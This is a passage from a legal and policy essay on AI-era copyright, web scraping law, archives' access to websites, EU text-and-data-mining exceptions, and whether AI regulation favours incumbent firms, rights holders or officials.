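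A judge could reasonably excuse the workshop because each student had to spend months writing a novel, so the number of competing novels can grow only slowly. The judge could also require proof that copying the plaintiff's own book caused her loss. A model trained on thousands of other romances would probably produce just as many competing novels without hers, and the same would be true of a workshop that used different stories. This requirement would protect teachers well, but it would also defeat most authors who sued AI companies.

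*Sega* is a serious obstacle to the dilution theory, at least in California, where it binds trial judges. In that case, a games company copied Sega's code so that it could sell competing games. The appeals court welcomed the new games because copyright exists to encourage more creative work, and it refused to let Sega use copyright to keep rivals out. Supporters of the theory can answer that the company produced only a handful of games and wrote them itself. But they would then be asking judges to change the result because of the number of new works, which is harder to describe as an ordinary application of old law than anything in *Ross*.

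For now, the danger to teachers and writers is only a prediction. No rights holder appears to have brought a dilution claim against a person who copied works to learn from them, and a publisher would have trouble showing that a workshop had reduced its sales.

### Artistic style

Copyright does not protect an artist's style. Anyone may paint bright swimming pools in the manner of David Hockney, as long as they don't copy a particular painting. Human artists rely on this freedom because they usually learn by imitation and often work in a style that someone else made popular. When ChatGPT users turned their family photos into pictures resembling Studio Ghibli films in 2025, the general look of the pictures did not infringe copyright.

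Style can be hard to separate from expression. In 1987 a federal court in New York ruled that a poster for the film *Moscow on the Hudson* infringed Saul Steinberg's *New Yorker* cover showing the view from Manhattan. The judge called style "one ingredient" of expression, but the poster also copied Steinberg's layout and the details of his buildings. A poster in the same sketchy style that showed a different city from a different angle would have been much less likely to infringe.

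Illustrators have asked for more protection for their styles because a client can now get a passable imitation of their work in seconds. The US Copyright Office declined to recommend such protection in its 2024 report on digital replicas. Adobe, which makes image-editing software, had proposed a narrower right in 2023 against people who deliberately use AI to impersonate an artist's style for commercial gain. Congress has not adopted it, and the pending NO FAKES bill covers voices and appearances but not styles.

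Adobe's proposal would leave an illustrator free to imitate Hockney by hand, but she might lose that freedom if she used an AI tool to fill in the water. The dilution theory could give style some protection without any new law. In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office counted works that resemble an author's style as a possible source of market harm. If judges accept that, an artist could use imitations of her style as evidence that training on her pictures was not fair use, even though each imitation would be legal on its own.

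## Scraping restrictions, archives and research

People who are free to copy something still need access to it, and if it exists only online, they often have to scrape it, which means collecting it from websites automatically. AI companies scrape on an enormous scale, and website owners have responded with lawsuits and technical barriers. Journalists, academics and archivists use the same methods and can face both, though the barriers appear to have hindered them far more than the lawsuits.

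### How a scraper works and what a site can see

A browser shows a page by requesting its code from the site's server. A scraper sends the same kind of request, but picks out the parts its owner wants and saves them. GIJN's *Web Scraping*, a guide for investigative journalists, notes that many data reporters use scrapers. A reporter who wants to know who wins a city's contracts might have to check 5,000 pages. At a minute each, this would take about two working weeks by hand, while a script that opened one page a second would finish in under an hour and a half. EBU's *Mastering data scraping*, from Europe's public broadcasters, teaches reporters to audit government tenders this way.

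A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows the links on them to find more. Search engines, archives and AI companies all run crawlers. Many sites post instructions for them in a file called robots.txt, which lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each should avoid. A newspaper can use it to ask GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, to avoid every page while allowing Google's crawler. Crawlers follow these instructions only if their operators program them to, because the file itself doesn't block access.

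To enforce its restrictions on scraping, a site has to identify visitors from little more than their internet addresses and the names their programs report. Anyone can make a scraper report the name of an ordinary browser and send its requests through thousands of rented addresses. Google publishes the addresses its crawlers use, so a site can check whether a visitor that claims to be Google really is. A reporter running a script from her laptop has no such list, so the site may be unable to tell her from a small AI start-up.

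Even when a crawler gives its real name, a site can't tell from the name how its pages will be used. Google uses the pages its search crawler collects for both AI summaries and ordinary links. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes a free copy of much of the web, which academics study and AI companies train on. The Internet Archive, another nonprofit, runs the Wayback Machine, which saves old versions of web pages for anyone to read. AI companies can scrape those copies too, so a site that wants to keep its articles away from them has some reason to block the archive.

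### How an anti-hacking law came to cover broken terms

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which Congress passed in 1986, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Companies can also sue under it. The Act doesn't define authorisation, so prosecutors and companies argued that a website's terms of use determined what access was authorised.

In 2008, federal prosecutors used this theory against Lori Drew, a Missouri woman who had helped create a fake MySpace profile to deceive a 13-year-old neighbour, who later killed herself. The CFAA charges depended on MySpace's rule against false profile information. A jury convicted Drew of misdemeanours, but the judge threw out the verdict in 2009 because the law would be too vague if it made any deliberate breach of a site's terms a crime. In 2011, prosecutors charged the activist Aaron Swartz, who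 had downloaded millions of academic articles from the JSTOR library over the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's network. He died in 2013, before his trial.

Companies had more success in civil cases. Power Ventures let people read their messages from several social networks in one place, using passwords they had willingly shared. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that Facebook could still revoke the company's access. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that Power Ventures violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after a cease-and-desist letter.

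The Supreme Court narrowed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. This broke his department's rules, but the Court held by six votes to three that he had not violated the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database. It compared access to a gate that is either up or down, so using permitted access for a bad purpose does not violate the Act. The majority warned that the government's reading would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity", such as reading the news on a work computer. The Court left open whether written terms alone can make access unauthorised.

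The Ninth Circuit applied this idea to scraping in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees might quit. The judges thought that a website open to everyone has no gate, so the CFAA probably didn't apply. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Blockbuster Ruling* quotes their worry about "information monopolies" if companies like LinkedIn could decide who may collect data that the companies don't own and already show to the public. But a trial judge later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ settled by accepting a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping the site.

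Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet, whose AI assistant can shop on Amazon for a logged-in customer. According to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions. Amazon sued, and in March 2026 a trial judge ordered Perplexity to stop. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the appeals court lifted the order on August 4 because it was probably "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity.

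EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed this as a commonsense reading. The reading should help people who make software for reading websites, such as price trackers and tools for blind users. But because it treats the user as the one who enters the site, it could also make her responsible for entering without permission. The court did not decide whether Comet's access was authorised, and it noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms.

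The CFAA is now a small risk for someone who reads or saves a public page, at least in the Ninth Circuit's states. Doing the same with pages behind a login is riskier, especially after a warning letter. Congress passed the Act 35 years before *Van Buren* narrowed it. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) uses the Act as a case study in the dangers of writing laws for particular technologies.

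### Terms that forbid scraping

As hiQ found, a scraper who hasn't broken the CFAA may still have broken a contract. X Corp. relied mainly on its terms of service when it sued Bright Data, a company that collects and sells public posts. Judge William Alsup dismissed the whole suit on May 9, 2024, but let X try again, according to Mealey's *Data Scraper Prevails In Spat With X Corp., Judge Finds Copyright Preemption*. Among other problems, X hadn't alleged any damage from the unauthorised access, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out X's Claims Against Data Scraper*.

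Alsup's other reason, pre-emption, could protect many more people. Pre-emption means that federal copyright law overrides state law, including contract law, in some cases. The Copyright Act expressly overrides state claims that are equivalent to copyright. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View of Copyright Preemption in Data Scraping Case* (2024) explains that courts look for an "extra element" that distinguishes a claim from a copyright claim, and disagree about whether a contractual promise is enough.

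Alsup avoided that disagreement by asking whether X's terms conflicted with what Congress wanted copyright law to do. X's users own their posts and only license them to X. If X could forbid everyone else to copy the posts, it would in effect give itself a copyright in them, without the limits Congress placed on copyright, such as fair use. X would also control things that nobody owns. A commentator on JD Supra gives likes, user names and short comments as examples, but doubts that copyright law can override a contract about material that copyright doesn't cover.

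A site's owner could also reply that a contract, unlike copyright, binds only the people who agree to it. That distinction is hard to maintain for a website's terms, which can apply to hundreds of millions of people who have never read them. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a guest post on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, argues that a contract that undercuts federal policy in this way shouldn't be enforceable.

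In November 2024, Alsup let X continue with narrower claims that scraping had strained its servers, but he did not revive its claims over the copying itself. Under his approach, a student who saves a few hundred public posts for a thesis would have a good defense if X sued over its terms. But his rulings don't bind other judges, and some courts might enforce the same terms. Staying logged out may also help. In January 2024, another judge in San Francisco ruled for Bright Data because Meta's terms did not cover collecting public data without using an account.

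Under its terms, X also claims $15,000 for every million posts that someone views or collects in 24 hours. Nobody could read a million posts in a day, but a research team with a scraper might collect more than that.

At least one platform has sued researchers who scraped its posts. In July 2023, X, which is owned by one of the world's richest men, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had scraped posts for a report on hate speech. X sought tens of millions of dollars for advertising it said it had lost. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, after eight months of litigation, writing that X was trying to punish the group for its speech. X appealed.

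### When a request becomes a lock

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids bypassing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress was thinking of locks on DVDs and software. The ban is separate from the ban on copyright infringement, and courts disagree about whether bypassing a lock for a lawful purpose, such as fair use, still violates section 1201.

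Ziff Davis, which owns CNET and Mashable, argued that robots.txt is a measure that controls access and that OpenAI had bypassed it. Judge Sidney Stein rejected this argument on December 15, 2025. He wrote that the file controls access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn (MLex, *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access*, 2025). Stein also found that ignoring the file was not circumvention (Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, 2025).

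Ziff Davis asked to add allegations that reputable crawlers obey robots.txt by default and that OpenAI had reprogrammed GPTBot to ignore it because obeying it interfered with its work. Stein (2025) refused the request on December 18 in *Opinion & Order*. He reasoned that even if the allegations were true, robots.txt would stop a crawler only if its creator had chosen to respect the file. The ruling helps people who write simple scripts, since many of these scripts never check robots.txt. If Ziff Davis had won, a student who ran one for homework could have broken a law meant to stop DVD piracy.

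PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) describes how Google's SearchGuard tries to block scrapers. When an unfamiliar visitor asks for search results, SearchGuard sends a small program, which the visitor's browser has to run to return details about itself. An ordinary browser does this without its user noticing, but most bulk scrapers fail. SerpApi, a company of about 42 people that sells Google's results to other firms, allegedly gets through by disguising its queries as human ones. Google also alleges that SerpApi solves a challenge once and shares the resulting pass with many other machines.

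Google sued SerpApi in December 2025 for scraping its search results. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case on July 20, 2026, permanently for results that contain no copyrighted material. Links and facts aren't copyrighted works, so copyright law doesn't protect a technical barrier around them. Some results also include licensed images, but Google hadn't shown that SearchGuard protected these with their owners' permission. Google refiled with more detail about its licences, and she dismissed the new complaint on November 9. She gave Google until November 30 to amend it or have the case permanently dismissed. Schwartz (2026) points out in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that the judge has not ruled that SerpApi's scraping is lawful.

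In a complaint filed in October 2025, Reddit accused SerpApi, two other scraping firms and Perplexity of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results. It alleged that the scraping firms collected almost three billion results pages in two weeks of July 2025. Oxylabs, a Lithuanian company and one of the scraping firms, replied that no company should claim to own public data that doesn't belong to it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Reddit Sues Perplexity, Others Over Alleged Data Scraping*.

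At the end of July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York let Reddit's main claims against SerpApi and Perplexity continue. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), he rejected SerpApi's argument that a measure can't control access to a page that any human can open, and compared SearchGuard to a door that uses facial recognition to admit only a home's residents. He thought some of the multi-sentence excerpts from Reddit posts were probably creative enough for copyright. Reddit, unlike Google, had also described terms in their agreement that required protection against unauthorised access.

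The two judges reached opposite results mainly because the companies alleged different facts. They agreed that disguising a scraper as a human visitor can count as circumvention, which matters more for researchers than who won. A newspaper that puts a similar check on its own articles would avoid both problems that defeated Google, because the articles are copyrighted and the newspaper can authorise the check itself.

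Neither ruling puts someone who opens a page in a browser and saves it at risk, because SearchGuard did not block her. A doctoral student studying what Google shows people about vaccines faces more risk if she collects the results with a disguised script. If she collected 10,000 pages this way and a court counted each page as a separate violation involving copyrighted material, the minimum damages of $200 per violation would total $2 million. According to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026), SerpApi applied the same calculation to Google's own figures and got at least $7.06 trillion in damages.

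A judge can reduce the damages if the student had no reason to think she was breaking the law, and must waive them for a nonprofit library, archive or university that proves it had no reason to think so. The Librarian of Congress can also grant exemptions from section 1201 every three years. An existing exemption helps university researchers who analyse films and e-books, but it probably doesn't cover search results. There appear to be no reports of anyone using section 1201 against a researcher for scraping a public website.

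The student can't easily avoid the risk by paying Google. Novaknown reports that Google's Custom Search service, which provides results to programs, is closed to new customers and will shut down on January 1, 2027. Google offers a fuller service only to partners.

### What archives and researchers have already lost

Most of the documented losses come from private decisions that no law requires. In August 2025, Reddit announced that it would limit the Wayback Machine to its homepage, because AI companies had been taking Reddit posts from the archive. The archive can still record which posts are popular each day, but not the discussions under them. Historians who want to study how people talked about a new drug or a local flood will have to rely on what Reddit chooses to keep and show them.

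News publishers have also restricted the Internet Archive's crawlers. In January 2026, the journalism site Nieman Lab examined a database of 1,167 news websites and found 241 whose robots.txt files barred at least one of them. *The New York Times* confirmed that it was also blocking the crawlers by technical means. *The Guardian* had restricted access to its articles, but told Nieman Lab it had not documented any AI company scraping its work through the archive.

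About 87% of the 241 sites belonged to one company, USA Today Co., so the figure mostly reflects one owner's decision about roughly 210 papers. Many of these are local papers, however, and an article that nobody else has saved can disappear if its publisher changes it, deletes it or goes out of business, and winning a lawsuit later would not bring it back.

Some gaps in the archive have causes other than blocking. The Wayback Machine took almost 90% fewer snapshots of 100 major news homepages after mid-May 2025, which the archive attributed to a breakdown in some of its own projects.

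*Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 paper by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, reported a wider survey of robots.txt files, covering 14,000 web domains. It looked at sites in C4, a large collection of web text that researchers and AI companies both use. In a single year, sites placed full restrictions on more than 5% of the text in C4 and more than 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. These percentages measure requests to stay away, not how many crawlers obeyed or how many studies became impossible. But a university is more likely to obey than a company that disguises its scraper, so the restrictions may reduce honest research more than they reduce AI training.

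The best-known evidence on cancelled studies concerns X, which ended free access to its data in 2023. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research then surveyed 167 researchers, who reported cancelling, suspending or changing more than 100 projects. About half said they were worried about legal action. Researchers who had lost access were probably more likely to answer, so the results don't show what share of all research on X was affected. AI was only one of several reasons X ended free access, as the company also badly needed money and complained about spam accounts.

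The law may still encourage private blocking. After the rulings in *Ziff Davis* and *Reddit*, a site may have a valuable claim under section 1201 if it installs a technical barrier, but it has none if it only asks crawlers to stay away through its robots.txt file. A publisher's lawyer could reasonably advise it to install the barrier, which would also stop archives that had always respected the robots.txt file. No publisher appears to have given this as its reason for blocking.

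### Why sites want to keep scrapers out

Heavy scraping can cost a site a lot of money. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth use for image and video downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of scrapers. Bots made up about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic, because they open obscure pages that the foundation doesn't keep ready on nearby servers. Read the Docs, which hosts manuals for free software, blocked AI crawlers in 2024 and cut its file downloads from about 800 gigabytes a day to 200, saving roughly $1,500 a month.

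Libraries and museums also struggle with scraper traffic. In a 2025 survey by the GLAM-E Lab, a research group that works with cultural institutions, 39 of 43 respondents reported a recent rise in traffic, and 27 of those 39 blamed bots collecting AI training data. The Internet Archive went offline for about an hour in May 2023 when someone sent it tens of thousands of requests a second for scanned texts. A ruling that sites may never block scrapers could therefore harm archives as well as help them.

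Some of these costs could justify narrower measures, such as limiting how many pages each visitor can open per minute. That would slow down a huge crawler but barely affect a reporter collecting 5,000 pages overnight. However, it works badly against companies that spread their requests over thousands of addresses, which are the ones sites most want to stop.

Publishers also lose readers when an AI product answers a question with information from their pages. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. Some of the difference may be because Google shows summaries for simple questions that people would not have read much about anyway. Still, a news site that depends on advertising would struggle if it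 lost many of these visits.

Google reportedly pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its data, and Engelmayer accepted that Perplexity had less reason to buy a licence if it could get the posts through SerpApi. This argument is stronger against a company selling a rival product than against an archive, though an archive's free copies may reduce what a licence is worth.

Reddit's users have their own interest in limits on scraping, because they ask for advice there about addiction, infertility or an abusive partner and may later delete the post. Engelmayer found it plausible that scrapers harm Reddit's reputation by undermining users' ability to delete what they wrote. The same concern applies to the Wayback Machine, and Reddit mentioned removed content when it restricted the archive. A historian may think the public record should include posts that a politician deleted, but few people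 would think it should include a teenager's deleted post about self-harm.

### What European law allows researchers to copy

The European Union gives researchers a clearer right to scrape than any American law. Its 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the use of software to analyse large amounts of text or other data. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities, libraries, museums and archives, copy works to mine them for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Material freely available online normally counts as lawfully accessible. The institutions can keep the copies to check their results later, as long as they store them securely.

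A website's terms can't take away the right in Article 3, because Article 7 makes contracts that contradict it unenforceable. A sociologist at a Dutch university can therefore ignore a clause against scraping when she collects public forum posts for a study, although she still has to follow data protection law. Sites may take only the measures necessary to keep their networks secure. If a technical lock stops her, governments are supposed to make sure she can get access, but she generally has to ask for it and can't break the lock herself.

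Article 4 covers everyone else, including companies and freelance journalists, for any purpose. Rights holders can opt out, and for material online the opt-out should be machine-readable. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose AI models must have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. A line in robots.txt can therefore have a legal effect in Europe that Stein refused to give it in New York. It can also bind people who have nothing to do with AI. If a publisher reserves its rights against all mining, a freelance reporter who wants to analyse 20,000 of its articles loses the protection of Article 4, though Article 3 would still protect a university researcher doing the same analysis.

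German courts have interpreted the research exception in Article 3 broadly. LAION, a nonprofit, copied a photographer's picture while building a free dataset of image links that companies later used to train AI. A Hamburg court ruled in September 2024 that the copying counted as scientific research, and an appeals court upheld the result in December 2025. This helps small research groups, but it may also encourage photographers to put their pictures behind a login, since they can't opt out of the exception.

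Neither exception would allow a European Wayback Machine, because both let people copy and analyse works but not republish them. Several national libraries in Europe archive their country's websites under separate laws, but readers often have to visit the library in person to see the copies. Someone in rural France may have to travel to check what a newspaper published last year.

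## Who gains when the rules reach too far

A restriction that shuts out people without money or lawyers can help those who have both. Reddit, for example, sells its users' posts to Google but limits what the Internet Archive can save. In AI law, three kinds of incumbent might benefit: large AI and platform companies, large rights holders, and officeholders. An incumbent can benefit from a law without having asked for it, and the evidence is much better for some of these claims than for others.

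### Why large firms might welcome a burden

Some compliance costs barely depend on a company's size. Every company needs a lawyer to read the statute and someone to answer takedown requests at weekends. If this costs $500,000 a year, a start-up with revenue of $2 million would spend 25% of it on compliance, which could easily be more than its profit. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend only 0.0025%, and it could gain more than that if the law kept a rival out of the market.

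Other costs grow with size. A platform that receives a million reports a year has to review far more than a small forum does, so the argument is weaker for a law whose main cost is reviewing reports.

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and mainly benefits it. An industry has a lot to gain from a favourable rule, while each voter loses too little to take an interest. Stigler thought industries would usually prefer limits on new competitors over government cash, because new firms would enter the market to share the cash.

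One of his examples was the trucking industry, which was taking business from the railways around 1930. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with trains.

Economists now call this regulatory capture, though Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* points out that Stigler's article never used the phrase. Stigler's article also includes a counterexample, which shows that small firms can have political influence too. When the US government limited oil imports in 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%. Later economists moved away from the idea that industries simply get the rules they want, according to ProMarket (2021). On the newer view, legislators will always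 hear from the industry, but other groups can also win if they organise.

Dickinson applies Stigler's theory to AI. Legislators often don't understand the technology, so they ask the companies that make it. Those companies can present their own habits as "best practices", which rivals with fewer resources or different systems may struggle to follow.

His main example is California's 2018 privacy law. A property developer had funded a ballot initiative on privacy, and legislators hurried to pass their own law before voters could approve the initiative. Lobbyists helped soften the text. In its own assessment, the state expected small firms to bear a disproportionate share of the costs.

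Dickinson's conclusion that the real alternative to the status quo is "whatever Google might wish the law to be" is stronger than his example supports. Google and Facebook each gave $200,000 to the campaign against the initiative, and Dickinson accepts that the law meaningfully expanded users' rights. The law also exempts most small businesses, unless they handle a lot of personal data or earn most of their money by selling it. The companies seem to have improved a law they would rather not have had, which fits the newer view better than Stigler's.

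### Companies that fought the rules

AI companies have sometimes asked for regulation. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Stigler expected industries to seek this kind of control over who can enter the market, although Altman also said that the rules shouldn't burden small companies.

The following year, OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed California's SB 1047, a bill on safety precautions for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Hardly any start-up could spend that much on one model, so the bill would have applied mainly to the companies that opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. X Corp. and xAI have also sued over several of the state laws on deepfakes and nudification.

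Whether a law costs small firms more than large ones, relative to their size, is a better test of capture than whether large companies support it. A supporter of capture theory could argue that large companies welcome the rules they expect to shape and oppose the rest. That may be true, but if both support and opposition count as evidence of capture, almost nothing could count against the theory.

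Some AI laws put lighter burdens on smaller companies. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in 2025, puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU's AI Act caps fines at either a fixed sum or a percentage of a company's worldwide revenue, and applies the higher cap to large companies and the lower one to small companies.

The laws most likely to affect ordinary people often have no such exemption. The Take It Down Act's deadline and the maximum penalties in Minnesota's nudification law apply to hobbyists too. Large technology firms support the NO FAKES bill, which would require even small sites to run a takedown system. The firms may just want a safe harbour, and their support alone doesn't show that they hope to exclude anyone.

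### What happened after Europe's privacy law

Laws on deepfakes, labels and takedowns are too new for there to be good data on how they affect competition. The closest precedent whose effects have been measured is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts how organisations collect, use and share personal data. Regulators could enforce it from May 25, 2018, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

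In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the outside companies that websites use to show advertisements, count visitors or host videos. Throughout 2018, they repeatedly loaded pages from more than 27,000 popular websites, appearing as a user in France, and recorded which of these companies each page contacted.

A week after enforcement began, websites were using 15% fewer vendors. They tended to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration, a measure of how far a few firms dominate, rose by 17%. Google and Facebook accounted for the increase. By the end of the year, overall concentration had returned to its earlier level, but in advertising, where it had risen by 25.3%, it was still 6.3% higher. Johnson and colleagues had no data on prices, so they couldn't tell whether the large vendors used their stronger position to charge more.

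Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, found much the same pattern on more than 110,000 websites. The market shrank after the GDPR, but Google lost less business than its rivals and so gained market share. Less popular websites cut their use of vendors the most. Websites outside the EU with no European audience also made cuts, though the law didn't apply to them. The data end six months after enforcement began.

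Studies of company accounts and mobile apps also suggest that small firms did worse than large ones under the GDPR. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (2022) estimates that the law reduced exposed firms' profits by 8%. The effect was almost twice as large at small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examines 4.1 million apps on Google's app store. It attributes the loss of about a third of them to the GDPR and finds that the number of new apps fell by half. It compares the store before and after the law, so other changes around the same time could explain part of the drop. European apps also became less intrusive, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Some of the lost apps may have depended on data their users would not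 have wanted to share.

Unlike some other studies, *Before and after GDPR* (2021) found that the law had no large effect on which companies' tracking software appeared in Android apps in the UK. Google and Facebook dominated both before and after it took effect.

Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviews this literature and concludes that the GDPR hurt competition, partly by harming smaller firms more. He explains that the size of the effect is hard to estimate because researchers need a group of firms that the law didn't affect, and many companies outside Europe changed their practices too. Enforcement was also patchy, and regulators issued no fines over websites' use of vendors until the end of 2020. The law also hurt large firms. By September 2022, Amazon, Meta and Google had received the seven largest GDPR fines.

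The most relevant finding for AI is that websites kept the biggest vendors. Under the GDPR, a website can be liable for what its vendors do with personal data, so it has a reason to choose a company with a good legal department. A small publisher worried about being sued over an AI tool's output would have a similar reason to choose a large supplier. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI already promise to cover certain copyright claims against their business customers. A start-up that made the same promise might not have the money to keep it.

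The GDPR figures can't be applied directly to AI laws. The GDPR restricts the personal data that advertising companies depend on, whereas a duty to label deepfakes takes away nothing that an AI company needs to build its product. Because the GDPR covers almost every organisation that handles personal data, the studies make it plausible that a broad and vague AI law would favour large firms, at least for a while. They offer little support for the same prediction about a law like SB 53, which spares small firms its heaviest duties.

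### Who can buy and sell a licence

Large rights holders would gain most directly if courts decided that AI companies need permission to train on copyrighted work. Suppose the legal work for each licence costs $20,000. A publisher with 100,000 books could license them all in one deal at a legal cost of 20 cents a book, while a novelist with one book might spend several times what her licence was worth. AI companies would therefore prefer to deal with owners of large catalogues, and a rich AI company could sign more of these deals than a start-up or a university laboratory.

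The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues that this market already works. In its brief supporting the authors' case against OpenAI, it describes "robust licensing markets" for AI training. The group cites OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press and Axel Springer, Amazon's with *The New York Times*, Perplexity's with Getty Images, and Stability AI's with Universal and Warner.

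These agreements are good evidence that AI companies can pay for material when they want to. Nearly all the sellers are large, though Princeton University Press, which is working with the company Cashmere on AI licensing, is a smaller example from the same brief. Intermediaries could also make licensing practical for individual authors, much as collecting societies let radio stations play songs without negotiating with every songwriter.

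A publisher's AI deal may not bring its authors much money. In 2024, HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 a book for a three-year AI licence and let them refuse. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its catalogue that year, and some of its authors complained that nobody had asked them. Reddit's users get no share of what Google pays for their posts.

Rights holders reply that free use would mainly benefit large AI companies. The Authors Guild (2026) says that "a torrent of AI-generated books" is already competing with human authors, and that OpenAI's models can displace them only because the company used their work. This is a serious argument against treating free use as neutral. A duty to pay could still protect the largest AI companies from smaller rivals, even if it moved some of their money to authors. Any estimate of how many start-ups it would exclude is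 a guess based on what licences cost.

A lawsuit can also put a competitor out of business before a court decides whether a licence was necessary. Ross Intelligence closed in 2021, saying that Thomson Reuters' lawsuit had left it unable to raise money. A judge ruled in 2025 that Ross had infringed.

### What authors received from Anthropic

The best figures on payments to individual authors come from *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims that remained after Judge Alsup's ruling. A judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026.

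The $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement covers 482,460 works, and rights holders had claimed 91.3% of them by April, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). It pays about $3,000 per work before costs and fees. The Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that the authors' lawyers asked for $187.5 million in fees, but the judge reduced this to about $101.56 million. The difference stays in the fund for rights holders.

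The first payments, about 70% of each award, were scheduled for the week of November 23, according to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement website. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they came to $2,203.56 per work. Self-published authors who own all their rights keep the whole amount. For traditionally published books, the default is an even split between author and publisher, or about $1,100 each. On those terms, a publisher with 5,000 books on the list would receive about $5.5 million.

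The settlement is more generous to small rights holders than ordinary licensing is, because an author with one book gets the same rate as a large publisher and doesn't have to negotiate. But it covers only books that had a standard identification number and were registered with the US Copyright Office in time. Registration is often routine for large publishers, but a self-published or foreign author may never have heard of the requirement.

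The court refused requests to widen the settlement, including those from authors who hadn't registered their books and from several Italian publishers. They can still sue Anthropic themselves, but without timely registration they generally can't claim statutory damages. They would have to prove how much money they lost or Anthropic gained, which is hard for a single book.

The $3,000 isn't a market price for training an AI model. The settlement releases Anthropic only from claims over past acquisition and copying of the listed books. It grants no future licence, and Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. Anthropic states that it didn't use the two pirate libraries to train any model it has released commercially.

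A payment of $1.5 billion would ruin almost any start-up, but a start-up could avoid this liability by not downloading pirated books. Alsup had ruled that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. Under his ruling, a small company needs enough money to buy the books, which is far less than it would need to license them.

### Officials and their critics

Officeholders could gain from laws that let them get criticism removed or force critics to defend it in court. California's AB 2839 let candidates and elections officials sue, and India's rules let the government itself order removals. The Take It Down Act gives officials no special right to request removals, but the president appoints the leaders of the agency that enforces it.

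Some laws define the harm in a way that suits politicians. A New Hampshire statute that Dickinson cites makes it illegal to distribute a deepfake in order to embarrass someone. Political satirists usually want to embarrass their targets, so they would depend heavily on any exception.

Even a law that treats everyone equally may be more useful to people in office. They attract more satire than unknown challengers do and often have staff who can file complaints. Officials who enforce the law can also choose whom to pursue. Dickinson quotes Justice Robert Jackson's warning that a prosecutor "will pick people he thinks he should get" and then look for an offence.

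His examples are the US tax agency's scrutiny of conservative Tea Party groups under President Obama and the Education Department's investigations of universities under President Trump. Both are disputed, and later reporting found that the tax agency had also scrutinised left-leaning groups. Neither involved an AI law, so they show how officials might misuse such a law but not that any officials have done so.

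The clearest American evidence is the three candidates' complaints about satirical mailers in Montana. The case is better evidence that politicians can use a deepfake law against a critic than that officeholders have a special advantage, because the law let the three complain as candidates. A challenger could have used it in the same way against a sitting politician's supporters.

Other politicians have said they want to use such laws. In March 2025, Trump told Congress he would use the Take It Down Act for himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online than he was. He may have been joking, and the Act's removal rule covers only intimate images.

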